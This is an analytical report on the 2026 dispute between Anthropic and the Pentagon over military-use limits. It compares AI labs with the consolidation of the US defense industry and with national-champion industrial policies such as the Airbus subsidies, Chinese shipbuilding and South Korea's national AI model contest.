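The government pointed to Anthropic's growth to argue that the label had done no harm. That evidence is weaker than it looks, and Lin gave the argument little weight, because she had suspended the broadest measures after only 27 days. Nobody knows what a year of Hegseth's boycott would have done. In those first weeks, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it, and law firms advised defense contractors to reconsider.

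Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the dispute cost it another $3 billion in sales, in line with its executives' warning, it would have lost about 8 percent of what it could have earned. Its sales were growing so fast that a loss of that size would be easy to miss.

Other things were also pushing sales up. Companies were buying coding agents as fast as the labs could supply them. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the government wanted it too. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it within weeks of a presidential order to stop using anything from Anthropic. The dispute also brought publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the weekend after the ban. Anthropic's costly short-term contracts for computing power suggest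 that it was short of capacity, in which case it could also have sold what departing customers had been using.

Anthropic's clearest loss is its defense business, which was a tiny share of its revenue by late 2026. A lab with little private revenue, like xAI in 2025 or one of the Korean startups, would have had to consider whether it could still pay its staff if it refused the same terms. Even Anthropic had help from a court that acted quickly.

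### Did the case teach other labs to drop their limits?

Every large competitor that signed for classified work accepted some version of "any lawful use", and all of them knew or soon learned what had happened to Anthropic. The order of events only partly supports the idea that Anthropic's punishment made them agree. xAI agreed before the ban. Hegseth had already made the term compulsory in a January memo, and in February he told Amodei that other vendors hadn't objected. Labs had also been loosening their military rules for years. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge to stay out of weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

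Google is the lab the ban most plausibly influenced, because it signed two months afterward. But it had given up its pledge a year earlier and might have signed anyway. OpenAI took the contract, publicly opposed Anthropic's designation, and then got an explicit sentence on surveillance added. Employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. These labs faced pressure from their staff and users as well as from the Pentagon, and in OpenAI's case the pressure from staff and users improved the terms.

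The lesson for other labs also depends on why the government acted, and the two courts disagree about that. If Lin is right, the government acted because Anthropic embarrassed officials in public, and a rival could keep its limits by negotiating quietly. If the appeals court is right, refusing the term was enough. Politics was also involved. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and in a leaked memo Amodei blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support the president and its support for AI regulation. A lab that believed this might keep its restrictions and hire a well-connected lobbyist. There has been only one case, under one administration and during a military conflict, so nobody can separate these explanations.

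The dispute was over limits on use, which are separate from a lab's safety testing. A lab could allow every lawful use and still test its models thoroughly. The court record contains no sign that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to test less, and military customers add a round of testing. Before a new version of Claude goes onto a defense system, the Pentagon and its cloud providers try it on prompts that imitate the intended work, without Anthropic's supervision.

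Testing and limits on use are connected, though, because a lab tests a model partly to find out what nobody should trust it to do. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous weapons as based on knowledge of how Claude fails. If the buyer can overrule that limit, the lab can respond to the failures it finds only by improving the model or declining to sell it. But no test could have removed Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, because a perfectly reliable model would make such surveillance easier.

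The appeals court's view of training could matter more for safety in the long run than the contract terms. The training that makes a model refuse to help with a biological weapon also produces the refusals that irritate officials. A lab worried about the 2018 law could build a more obedient version for the government and leave its commercial models alone. Anthropic had already done roughly this. In 2025, a federal health agency had trouble because it was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But separate versions cost money to train and test, and a smaller lab may prefer to make its only model less restrictive.

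### Who should set the limits on military use?

The government's case rests on democratic accountability, not on the insults or the four-page memo. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress can question or overrule both, while nobody elected Amodei. The appeals court made the point in constitutional terms, writing that it is for "the President and the Secretary of War" to balance the risks of a new technology. Anthropic conceded part of this in its refusal, when Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

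The argument is also practical. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't call a supplier to ask for an exception. If five labs each attached their own conditions, the military would have to keep track of what each model may do, and a company could change its conditions when its management or investors changed. Missile manufacturers, by comparison, don't choose the targets. Some people who share Anthropic's worries about surveillance might still not want software companies to have that kind of influence over an elected government, since they might dislike the next company's conditions.

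The argument is stronger against a veto than against a refusal to sell. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Hegseth said there were plenty of others. Switching would have left military decisions entirely to officials. Manufacturers also tell militaries what their products can't safely do, and an air force that ignores an aircraft's maximum load will lose aircraft. Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons resembles such advice, so officials had reason to want it even if they kept the final decision.

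The democratic objection has more force on surveillance, where the company was making a political judgment. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and an AI model can combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals at very little cost. Congress could forbid that, or require a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires. Either law would apply equally to every vendor's model, so no lab would lose a contract for insisting on it.

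## What did consolidation do to the US defense industry, and does AI resemble it?

The Pentagon could move most of its work off Anthropic's models within months because other labs were ready to take over. It rarely has that option with weapons. By its own count, three American companies could build a fighter or bomber in 2020, down from eight in 1990, and one could build a tank, down from three. If AI labs merged or left the market the way weapons makers did, a government that wanted safer models might have nobody else to buy them from.

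### How the defense industry shrank

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest defense contractors to dinner at the Pentagon without telling them why. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta and named the evening the Last Supper, recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that when he asked the reason, Aspin said he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then used a graph to show the guests that the industry had more companies than the shrinking budget could support, and encouraged them to merge.

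After inflation, spending on weapons and equipment fell 60 percent between 1985 and 1995. But Korb (1996) pointed out in *Merger Mania* that it had more than doubled over the previous five years, so by 1995 it was only about 14 percent below its 1980 level. The Pentagon had concluded in an internal study that it needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one maker of bombers instead of three.

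In July 1993 the Pentagon also began reimbursing contractors for some of the costs of merging, such as closing factories and laying off workers. Critics called this "payoffs for layoffs". John Deutch, the official responsible, didn't announce the change, which he described as a clarification of existing rules. Congress found out nine months later, when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million of the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space division. Congress then required a senior official to certify that the savings from each merger should exceed the costs.

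By late 1998 the Pentagon had paid $315 million toward seven mergers and estimated its net savings at $2.1 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998). GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, thought some of the expected savings had little to do with the mergers, because Lockheed had already planned some of the job cuts. The merged companies took an average of 21 months to include the savings in the rates they used to price contracts, and in that time the Pentagon awarded them about $3.9 billion of fixed-price work.

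Antitrust officials could have stopped these mergers. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, thinks the Pentagon's encouragement helped some of them escape challenges they deserved. But in 1998 the Pentagon supported the Justice Department when it moved to block a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal. Antitrust agencies still rely on the Pentagon's advice about the industry, as they acknowledged in a 2016 letter described in GovConWire's *Weekly Roundup May 9-May 13 2016* (2016).

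Mullins argues that the dinner gets too much of the blame for consolidation. By one estimate, the number of companies supplying key defense sectors had already fallen by two-thirds between 1982 and 1987. Mullins also cites research that found defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked military spending. The Pentagon probably sped up a consolidation that would have happened anyway.

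Many suppliers had also lost their other customers by then. In 1981 the Reagan administration ended a subsidy that had covered half the cost difference between American and foreign shipyards. Commercial shipbuilding collapsed while Navy orders grew, and by 1985 military work made up 93 percent of the industry's business. When the Navy cut its orders, the shipyards had almost no other customers.

### Did 51 companies become 5?

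The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives the best-known figure for the consolidation, a drop from 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors before the 1990s mergers to 5 after them. The figure is misleading. The department cites a 2002 federal commission on aerospace, but the commission's summary gave a drop from more than 70 suppliers in 1980 to five, according to AIN's *US aerospace health jeopardy* (2008).

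An older version of the 51 figure appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), where 51 companies that existed in 1984, some of them subcontractors, had merged into five, with Litton in place of General Dynamics. The figure therefore counts the predecessors of five large companies, starting nine years before the Last Supper, and leaves out every company that stayed independent. Thousands of firms still contracted directly with the Pentagon in 2000, when the five largest received 31 percent of its contract spending, up from 22 percent in 1990.

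The department's counts for particular weapons are more useful:

| Type of weapon or equipment | Suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Even these figures need some correction. The two rocket suppliers listed for 2020 are Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which had sold their large rockets through a joint company since 2006. The list omits SpaceX, which won about 40 percent of the military's main launch program that August. But the number of missile and aircraft suppliers did fall, and the decline was over by 1998. For aircraft, it had begun much earlier. *Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry* (Birkler, Bower and colleagues, 2003) lists 11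 prime contractors in 1960.

### Did the mergers raise prices?

The Department of Defense acknowledges that studies haven't found a strong link between consolidation and program prices, though it warns in its summary that companies with fewer rivals could charge more. In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020), Carril and Duggan looked for such a link in 4.3 million contract awards and modifications from 1985 to 2001.

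Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would be misleading, because a company that invents a better radar may take over the radar market and get contracts without bidding, even without a merger. Carril and Duggan therefore studied four large mergers, which created Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin and enlarged Boeing and Raytheon. Each merger affected some products far more than others.

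They divided the Pentagon's purchases into 97 product markets. To measure concentration, they squared each company's market share and added up the results, which gives 1 for a monopoly and nearly 0 for a market with many small firms. If two companies with shares a and b merge and nothing else changes, this measure rises by 2ab. For the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta in 1995, that gives:

| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Expected rise | Actual rise a year later |
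|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons such as guns | 0.02% | 20.68% | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Carril and Duggan then compared markets where the mergers should have raised concentration a lot with markets where they should have barely changed it. They ran the same test on the blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Competition didn't decline in the markets those two shared, although it should have if companies had just been merging where they expected to get contracts without bidding.

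A merger of two companies with 10 percent of a market each had these effects:

- The share of spending that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after a single bid, rose by about 7 percentage points. The average was 42 percent.
- The share of spending under cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, rose by about 5 points. The average was 15 percent.
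- Total spending in the market fell by roughly 9 percent, though this estimate is imprecise.

The records didn't include how many items the Pentagon bought, so Carril and Duggan couldn't calculate the price of a missile and instead tracked the costs of 194 major weapons programs. After a merger, the merged companies' programs cost 1 to 2 percent more than expected, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The standard error allows for anything from a 9 percent fall to a 13 percent rise.

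The mergers clearly reduced competition, but there is no good evidence that they raised costs. The merged companies may have become more efficient, but Carril and Duggan think the government's buying power mattered more, because a supplier that overcharges its main customer risks losing future orders. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes that antitrust officials don't accept that buying power protects the government as well as competition does.

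The study also couldn't measure quality. Carril and Duggan point out that a contractor with fewer rivals might keep its price the same but do less field testing. The shift to cost-plus contracts could have weakened that incentive. In Hart and colleagues' model, a contractor skimps on quality because it keeps the money it saves. If the government pays for each test, the contractor gains little by skipping one.

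### Why it is hard to punish one of a few suppliers

A submarine yard costs billions of dollars, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*. It can't be used for much else, so no newcomer will build one in the hope of an order, and the owner of an existing yard has little fear of being replaced by a rival. If the Navy stopped buying, the welders would find other jobs and the yard might close. In 1998 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Jacques Gansler, said the department might accept inefficiency and pay subsidies just to keep submarine construction going.

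In the 1970s, the political scientist James Kurth described a similar pattern in aircraft and missiles, which he called the follow-on imperative. When a large production line was about to run out of work, the government tended to give its owner a new contract, often for a successor to the same weapon. A company that expects a new contract because its production line is running out of work has less reason to worry about how well it did on the last one.

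Competition also tends to end once the Pentagon has chosen a design. Across all purchases, it awards 50 to 60 percent of spending competitively, but for major weapons and equipment only 15 to 40 percent. One reason is that it often has to extend a contract with the original manufacturer because bringing in a second would cost too much. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a prime contractor in that position can dictate prices and schedules.

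Officials can debar a contractor, which normally keeps it from winning new federal contracts for up to three years. But they rarely debar large prime contractors, and the rules allow exceptions for compelling reasons. Boeing remained one of the Pentagon's main suppliers after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed.

The Air Force punished Boeing in 2003 after learning that the company had obtained a rival's confidential documents during a rocket competition. It suspended three Boeing units and moved seven launches to Lockheed Martin. It lifted the suspension after 20 months, and the next year the two companies combined their launch businesses, which left the Air Force with only one supplier of large rockets.

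The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a clearer case of a safety failure. Morton Thiokol was NASA's only supplier of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. The night before the launch in January 1986, its engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared that cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. A seal failed the next day, and seven astronauts died. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

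After the Challenger accident, Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees, but NASA kept buying its boosters and had it redesign the faulty joint. NASA hired Lockheed in 1989 to develop a replacement, but Congress canceled the project in 1993. Thiokol and its successors supplied boosters for every remaining shuttle flight. NASA was in a poor position to punish the company because it had no other supplier and its own officials had pushed for the launch.

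NASA later paid for two suppliers, which let it be more careful. In 2014 it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. When thrusters on Boeing's capsule failed in June 2024 with two astronauts aboard, NASA brought the capsule home empty and the crew returned on a SpaceX capsule. NASA later cut Boeing's order from six flights to four. If Boeing had been the only supplier, NASA would have been under far more pressure to decide that its capsule was safe enough.

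### How AI differs

Sales to the US government make up about 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue, according to Carril and Duggan, while Anthropic expected public sector customers to provide less than 1 percent of its revenue in 2026. The Pentagon therefore has much less buying power over a large lab than over Lockheed. But the lab doesn't need a follow-on contract to keep its engineers employed, so if the Pentagon dropped it after an accident, it could survive on private sales, and the Pentagon could hire it again once the lab had fixed the problem.

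The US military can switch AI suppliers more easily than aircraft suppliers. An air force depends on an aircraft's manufacturer for parts and upgrades for decades, but the Pentagon largely replaced Anthropic's models within months over contract terms. It could also replace the models of a lab with poor safeguards. Switching would be harder if the military built a particular model into its weapons, because it would have to retest each weapon with the new model.

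AI looks more like defense in its fixed costs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's models: $4 to 5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 to 100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Labs also pay for failed experiments and for the computers that serve their customers. Few companies can raise enough money for all this.

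Grogan nevertheless argued in March 2026 that expensive training no longer protected the leading labs, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had caught up. That overstated their progress. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

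Still, a six-month-old model would be good enough for a lot of government work. A government that has downloaded it can keep using it even if every supplier refuses to sell. Nothing comparable exists for submarines. A lab's computers are also easier to reuse than a submarine yard, since another company can rent them if the lab loses its customers.

**Classified access.** Vetting like Anthropic's takes so long that a startup might run out of money before it could do top secret work. Labs also need employees with security clearances and a cloud provider that can handle classified data. These barriers resemble those in defense, although several large technology companies have already overcome them.

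### What newcomers to defense had to do

Some outsiders have broken into the defense industry. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for ordering a large batch of rockets from the Boeing-Lockheed joint venture without competition, and the Air Force certified SpaceX to compete the following year. By April 2025, SpaceX had won 28 of the 54 launches in the latest round of orders for the military's most demanding missions. The software company Palantir sued the Army in 2016. The judge ruled that the Army had ignored a 1994 law requiring it to consider commercial products before ordering custom ones, and Palantir later won a contract for the intelligence system in dispute.

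Anduril, founded in 2017 by technology entrepreneurs, develops products with investors' money and then offers them to the military. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build prototypes of drones that fly alongside fighter jets.

All three companies had wealthy backers who could wait years for orders. SpaceX also had NASA and commercial satellite operators as customers. A small company with a better design but less money probably wouldn't have lasted long enough to win in court. AI labs have had an easier time, since the Pentagon invited in four of them at once in 2025. A newcomer that builds a safer model can also sell it to banks and software companies before selling it to the government.

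But newcomers can become dominant too. SpaceX now launches more of the military's satellites than anyone else, and since its merger with xAI it also sells AI models to the Pentagon. If one of those models proved unsafe, officials might hesitate to punish a company they need to launch satellites.

### What would make AI more like defense?

The most important change would be a collapse in private demand, like the one that left the shipyards dependent on the Navy. If businesses decided that AI wasn't worth its price, labs with huge computing bills would look for acquirers or government contracts. Defense mergers averaged $10 to 11 billion a year when budgets were falling and $4.5 billion a year during the growth after 2001, according to a study cited by the Department of Defense. Labs' revenue is still growing quickly, so there is no sign of such a collapse yet.

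Governments would also have to let the surviving labs merge. Antitrust officials became less tolerant of defense mergers after the 1990s, and Lockheed Martin dropped its purchase of the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued. Antitrust officials could still make an exception for AI if national security officials argued that America needed one or two giant labs to compete with China.

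A lasting split between military and commercial models would have a similar effect. Grogan expects a permanent classified branch of AI, with its own data and rules. Labs have taken a first step by adapting their commercial models for the government. If the military's models became separate, they would have only one customer, and private buyers would no longer help find their faults. The Pentagon might then have to place follow-on orders to keep specialized teams together.

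The Justice Department opposed the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman partly because the new company would have made both aircraft and the electronics inside them. It could have chosen its own electronics every time, and competing suppliers would have disappeared. A similar conflict of interest already exists in AI, where a few companies own the clouds through which the Pentagon runs other companies' models. Google and Amazon also make their own models, and Amazon has invested at least $8 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft about $13 billion in OpenAI. A cloud company could make a rival's model slower or harder to buy on a classified network, even if the rival's model was safer.

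## Do national champion policies work, and which firms survive them?

The Pentagon encouraged mergers in the 1990s because it had less money to spend, whereas governments that back national champions usually want a firm that can compete with foreign rivals, and many will spend heavily to get one. Economists have studied such policies in aircraft, shipbuilding, steel and other industries. They have mostly measured profits and productivity rather than safety, but their work gives a fair idea of which firms remain after a government has chosen some to support.

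### The arguments for and against champions

Scale is the simplest argument for a national champion. Designing an airliner or training a large model costs the same however many customers the firm finds, so one large firm may spend less per customer than three small ones. Firms also improve with practice, and a government may want to support a firm until it catches up with its rivals. Other companies benefit too, when they hire the firm's engineers or copy its methods.

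Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, give national security as one reason for industrial policy. A country becomes safer when it depends less on foreign suppliers, but an individual buyer gets little of that benefit and won't pay for it. Another reason they give is that some investments are profitable only if another company invests at the same time, and a government can coordinate the two.

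Most of these arguments support helping a whole industry. Only scale, and the contest with a foreign champion described below, give a government much reason to favor one firm over its domestic rivals.

The usual objections to national champion policies are that officials don't know enough to choose well and that firms will lobby to be chosen. A protected firm may also stop trying so hard. China's record in AI shows how difficult the choice is. In 2017 its science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to a national AI team and gave each a specialty, such as driverless cars for Baidu. Alibaba later built some of the country's best language models, but so did DeepSeek and Moonshot, which didn't exist when the ministry drew up its list.

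### Airbus, Boeing and the entry game

Suppose the world market for a new airliner has room for only one manufacturer. Teaching slides from Pearson Addison-Wesley (2009) give Airbus and Boeing these profits:

| | Boeing produces | Boeing stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Airbus produces** | Each loses $5 billion | Airbus earns $100 billion, Boeing nothing |
| **Airbus stays out** | Boeing earns $100 billion, Airbus nothing | Neither earns anything |

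Without government help, whichever company commits first gets the market. Suppose the European Union promises Airbus $25 billion if it produces. Airbus will earn $20 billion if Boeing also produces and $125 billion if Boeing doesn't, so it will produce whatever Boeing does. Boeing can see this and stays out to avoid losing $5 billion. Europe has spent $25 billion to earn $125 billion and is $100 billion better off. Economists call this strategic trade policy, and *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) gave an early account.

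Macmillan's textbook chapter *High-Technology Export Subsidies* judges a subsidy by whether it brings in more profit than it costs. Suppose Europe gives Airbus $25 billion, expecting Boeing to leave the market, but Boeing is slightly more efficient than Europe thought and would earn $5 billion even with Airbus competing. Boeing stays, Airbus earns $20 billion, and Europe loses $5 billion overall. A small error about a rival's costs has turned a huge expected gain into a loss. If the United States responds with its own $25 billion subsidy, both companies produce and both governments lose $5 billion.

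The real contest ended more like these last two cases. Airbus first won a significant share of the market in the late 1970s, according to Baldwin and Krugman. Boeing stayed in business, but Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and McDonnell Douglas merged into Boeing in 1997. The survivors were the subsidized newcomer and the strongest incumbent, though Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had also hurt each other by launching similar jets at about the same time. Europe and the United States later took each other to the World Trade Organization, which found that both Airbus and Boeing had received illegal subsidies.

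Several AI labs already share the market, so a subsidy in France or South Korea is unlikely to drive out OpenAI. The subsidy is more likely to hurt a lab that is already struggling, perhaps in a third country.

In this game, a government that wants to scare off a foreign rival also has a reason to be wary of expensive safety rules, unless it pays for the safety work itself. Suppose Europe makes Airbus spend $22 billion of its own money on safety. Airbus would now lose $2 billion if Boeing also produced, so Boeing might no longer believe that Airbus would go ahead.

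### Many recipients or a few?

In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) tested whether subsidies work better when many firms share them, using data on China's large and medium-sized manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. In their theory, two firms prefer to work in different industries so they don't have to compete. If the government draws both into the same industry on equal terms, each has to become more efficient to stay ahead of the other. A tax break for only one of them doesn't have this effect.

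They measured how widely officials spread the money by adding up the firms' squared shares, as Carril and Duggan did for defense markets, and subtracting the total from 1. The result is 0 if one firm gets everything and 0.9 if ten firms get equal amounts. They left out each firm's own subsidy when calculating its score, because a firm that attracts a lot of support may be unusually good or unusually weak.

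Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale, which rises as subsidies are spread more widely, was associated with productivity 3.9 percentage points higher. Having ten equal recipients instead of one corresponds to a difference of about 3.5 points. The figures for tax breaks and low-interest loans were larger. The estimate for subsidies was about three times as large when the measure gave more weight to younger firms, but no larger when it gave more weight to larger firms. Officials may have spread subsidies more widely in places that were improving for other reasons, so the true effect could be smaller.

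Three of the economists have since recommended competition-friendly subsidies for Europe. They argue that supporting less concentrated industries can also reduce lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *Economics Nobel Laureate Backs ‘Competition-Friendly’ Subsidies*.

A more productive lab gets a stronger model for its money, but in the race models of Gan and of Armstrong and colleagues, pressure to stay ahead of rivals leads labs to skimp on precautions. Spreading support across many labs could therefore work as industrial policy but undermine safety, unless the labs also have to compete on safety.

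### The shipyards that China paid for

Chinese shipbuilding shows what can happen when support is easy to get. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied the industry from 1998 to 2014, when China became the world's largest shipbuilder. No one publishes figures for the subsidies, so they estimated them from how much Chinese shipyards' costs fell after the policy began. They then simulated the industry with and without each kind of support.

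| Subsidy | Estimated amount, 2006–2013 | Extra profit per yuan if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a shipyard | 431 billion yuan | 0.32 yuan |
| Building ships | 156 billion yuan | 0.50 yuan |
| Expanding a shipyard | 37 billion yuan | 0.74 yuan |

With all three in place, each yuan of subsidy added only 0.18 yuan to the shipyards' lifetime profits. The policy raised China's share of the world market by about 40 percent, mostly at the expense of South Korea and Japan. But 143 firms entered the industry between 2006 and 2013, compared with the 64 that would have entered without subsidies, and slightly fewer firms left than would have otherwise. Many of the new firms were small and inefficient, and orders fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2020 the number of active shipyards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

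The government changed course in 2009 by blocking new entrants, and from 2013 it published a "White List" of firms that would get priority for support. Barwick and colleagues compared 56 firms on the first list with the 56 they expected to be most profitable. Only 31 firms were on both lists. The government's list had more state-owned firms, and the economists think this may be because the government had poor information or was influenced by interest groups.

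Production and investment subsidies would have returned 71 percent of their cost if only the best 56 firms had received them, compared with 37 percent if every firm had. Temporary support also did better than permanent support, and it worked best when it lasted three to five years.

Shipbuilding was a poor candidate for a champion policy for two reasons that may not apply to AI. Shipyards had little power over prices, so there were few foreign profits to capture, and their technology was mature, so their costs didn't fall with practice. AI labs are fewer and learn a lot from each model they train. The returns to picking a good lab could therefore be higher, but a lab's prospects are probably harder to judge than a shipyard's costs.

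### Can a government let losers go?

Juhász and colleagues show that poor performance in a subsidized industry doesn't prove the subsidy failed. Many economists had drawn that conclusion from older studies, which often found that subsidized industries did worse than others. But subsidized industries lag both when a corrupt government gives money to friends whose firms perform badly and when a well-meaning government gives money to industries held back by a problem it can't completely fix, so the data look the same.

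Newer studies look for government support that began for reasons outside the industries themselves, and their results are more favorable to these policies. In the 1970s, South Korea pushed into heavy industry because its leaders feared for the country's security and wanted to make their own weapons. The targeted industries raised their output and productivity, and the industries that bought from them benefited too. Barwick and colleagues note that the policy also helped large family-owned conglomerates dominate the economy.

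Other cases were less successful. Nineteenth-century North American shipbuilders sheltered from British competition switched from wood to metal, but there is little sign that they became competitive abroad. A study of steel policies across many countries linked such policies to lower exports from steel-using industries in developing countries. Juhász and colleagues conclude that these policies often change what a country produces, but proving that the change was worth the cost is much harder.

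They think a government needs to be able to stop supporting losers, but doesn't need to be good at picking winners. The US Energy Department guaranteed loans to both Tesla and the solar company Solyndra. Tesla's success could pay for a lot of failures, but the government kept backing Solyndra long after it was clear the company wouldn't survive. Clear benchmarks and close monitoring make it easier to end support in time.

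In AI, those benchmarks would have to cover safety and security as well as commercial results. An official who looked only at sales would consider a lab with an excellent model and careless security a success. A government could therefore be good at dropping commercial failures and still never withdraw support from a dangerous lab that sells well.

### Siemens and Alstom

A government can also create a champion by letting two rivals merge. In 2017, Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France agreed to combine their train businesses. Both governments supported the deal because two years earlier China had merged its two main train manufacturers into a giant called CRRC.

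The European Commission blocked the Siemens-Alstom rail merger in February 2019. It expected the deal to reduce competition in high-speed trains and in signaling, the equipment that keeps trains from colliding. It also thought China's CRRC was unlikely to challenge European manufacturers at home soon. The French and German economy ministers objected strongly and proposed giving governments a way to overrule such decisions.

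Siemens and Alstom both survived without the merger. Alstom bought the train business of Canada's Bombardier in 2021 and then struggled with some of the contracts it inherited. CRRC has won some orders in Europe but has displaced neither company. In 2024 it withdrew a bid to supply trains to Bulgaria after the Commission began investigating its subsidies. The investigation gave Europe a way to deal with a subsidized rival without merging Siemens and Alstom.

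If two American labs asked to merge, they could make a better case that foreign competition was close, since the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. But private customers could switch to that model if the merged lab raised its prices. The Pentagon couldn't switch, so the merger would cost it more than it would cost most buyers. The Pentagon would also have one fewer lab to compare with the others on safety.

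### One champion, many champions or a contest

The way a government chooses affects which labs leave the market. The evidence from other industries suggests roughly this:

| Policy | Which labs leave | Mergers | New labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One champion | Domestic rivals that can't match its chips and staff | The champion may buy its weaker rivals | Few, because investors expect the champion to win |
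| Many champions | Few, if the support is generous | Little extra reason to merge | Many if the list stays open, few if it closes |
| Elimination contest | Losers without other money | Losers may join a surviving team | Many before the first round, then very few |

Saudi Arabia comes close to having a single national champion in Humain, which the state owns. China has kept many private labs competing and steers them through permits, access to computing power and other means. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that nationalizing a leading lab could drive away its best researchers and slow it down.

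The United States has named many national champions but offers them little. Stan reports that in October China cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models abroad, but an American lab won't go out of business because it loses a sale to DeepSeek. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year without it being named a champion, and it was under a Pentagon ban for much of that time. The list of champions will probably matter more to smaller software companies than to any frontier lab.

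Closer ties with security agencies could do more to keep new firms out of the market. The Cairo Review predicts that the leading American labs will stay private but work under a regime like the one for defense contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. A startup would find it hard to join such a regime.

South Korea's contest has changed labs' fortunes the most. Motif Technologies joined when the ministry added a place after the first cut. By August 2026 it had a model that scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. The company filed an objection and asked to see the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but the other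 three teams went on without it.

*'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reproduces a briefing at which officials explained the decision. They rated Motif's technology as world class but found its model less usable than the others. The gap between first and last place was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 from the expert judges and 5 from users. A team could therefore lead by 4 points on benchmarks and still trail by up to 7.4 on the expert and user scores combined.

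The ministry may have been right that a model has to be useful as well as clever. But Motif lost its state-funded chips six months after joining, while each survivor got chips that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for half a year. That is a small sum for LG or SK, but it could determine what a startup can train. Officials offered Motif no special help beyond the chance to apply to other programs.

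South Korea has done well in one respect. It has shown that it can drop both a famous company and a technically strong one, so no team can assume that government support will continue. But it has also kept changing the rules. The day after the August cut, *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (유, 2026) reported that officials doubted whether a contest among domestic firms could produce a global competitor. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reported that by late September officials were considering whether to hold the final round at all.

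The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but its focus will shift toward models for particular industries. A separate program will start in March to build a model that can compete with the best Chinese open-weight models (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, almost nine times the original contest's budget.

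Companies that want this money must match it with private funding, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Few Korean startups could raise that much alone, so the condition favors the conglomerates and gives smaller labs a reason to join them. The government has also considered setting up a special company to build the model, though in September the ministry said it had made no decision. If the government sets up the company, South Korea will have gone from five competing teams to something close to a single champion in under two years.

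### Do selectors look at safety?

Safety barely appears in the rules of these programs. South Korea's August round divided the points among benchmarks, expert judges and users, as the first round had. The ministry's account of the scoring lists no safety item, although the expert judges may have considered safety. The American export program's criteria cover security but not the testing of a model's behavior.

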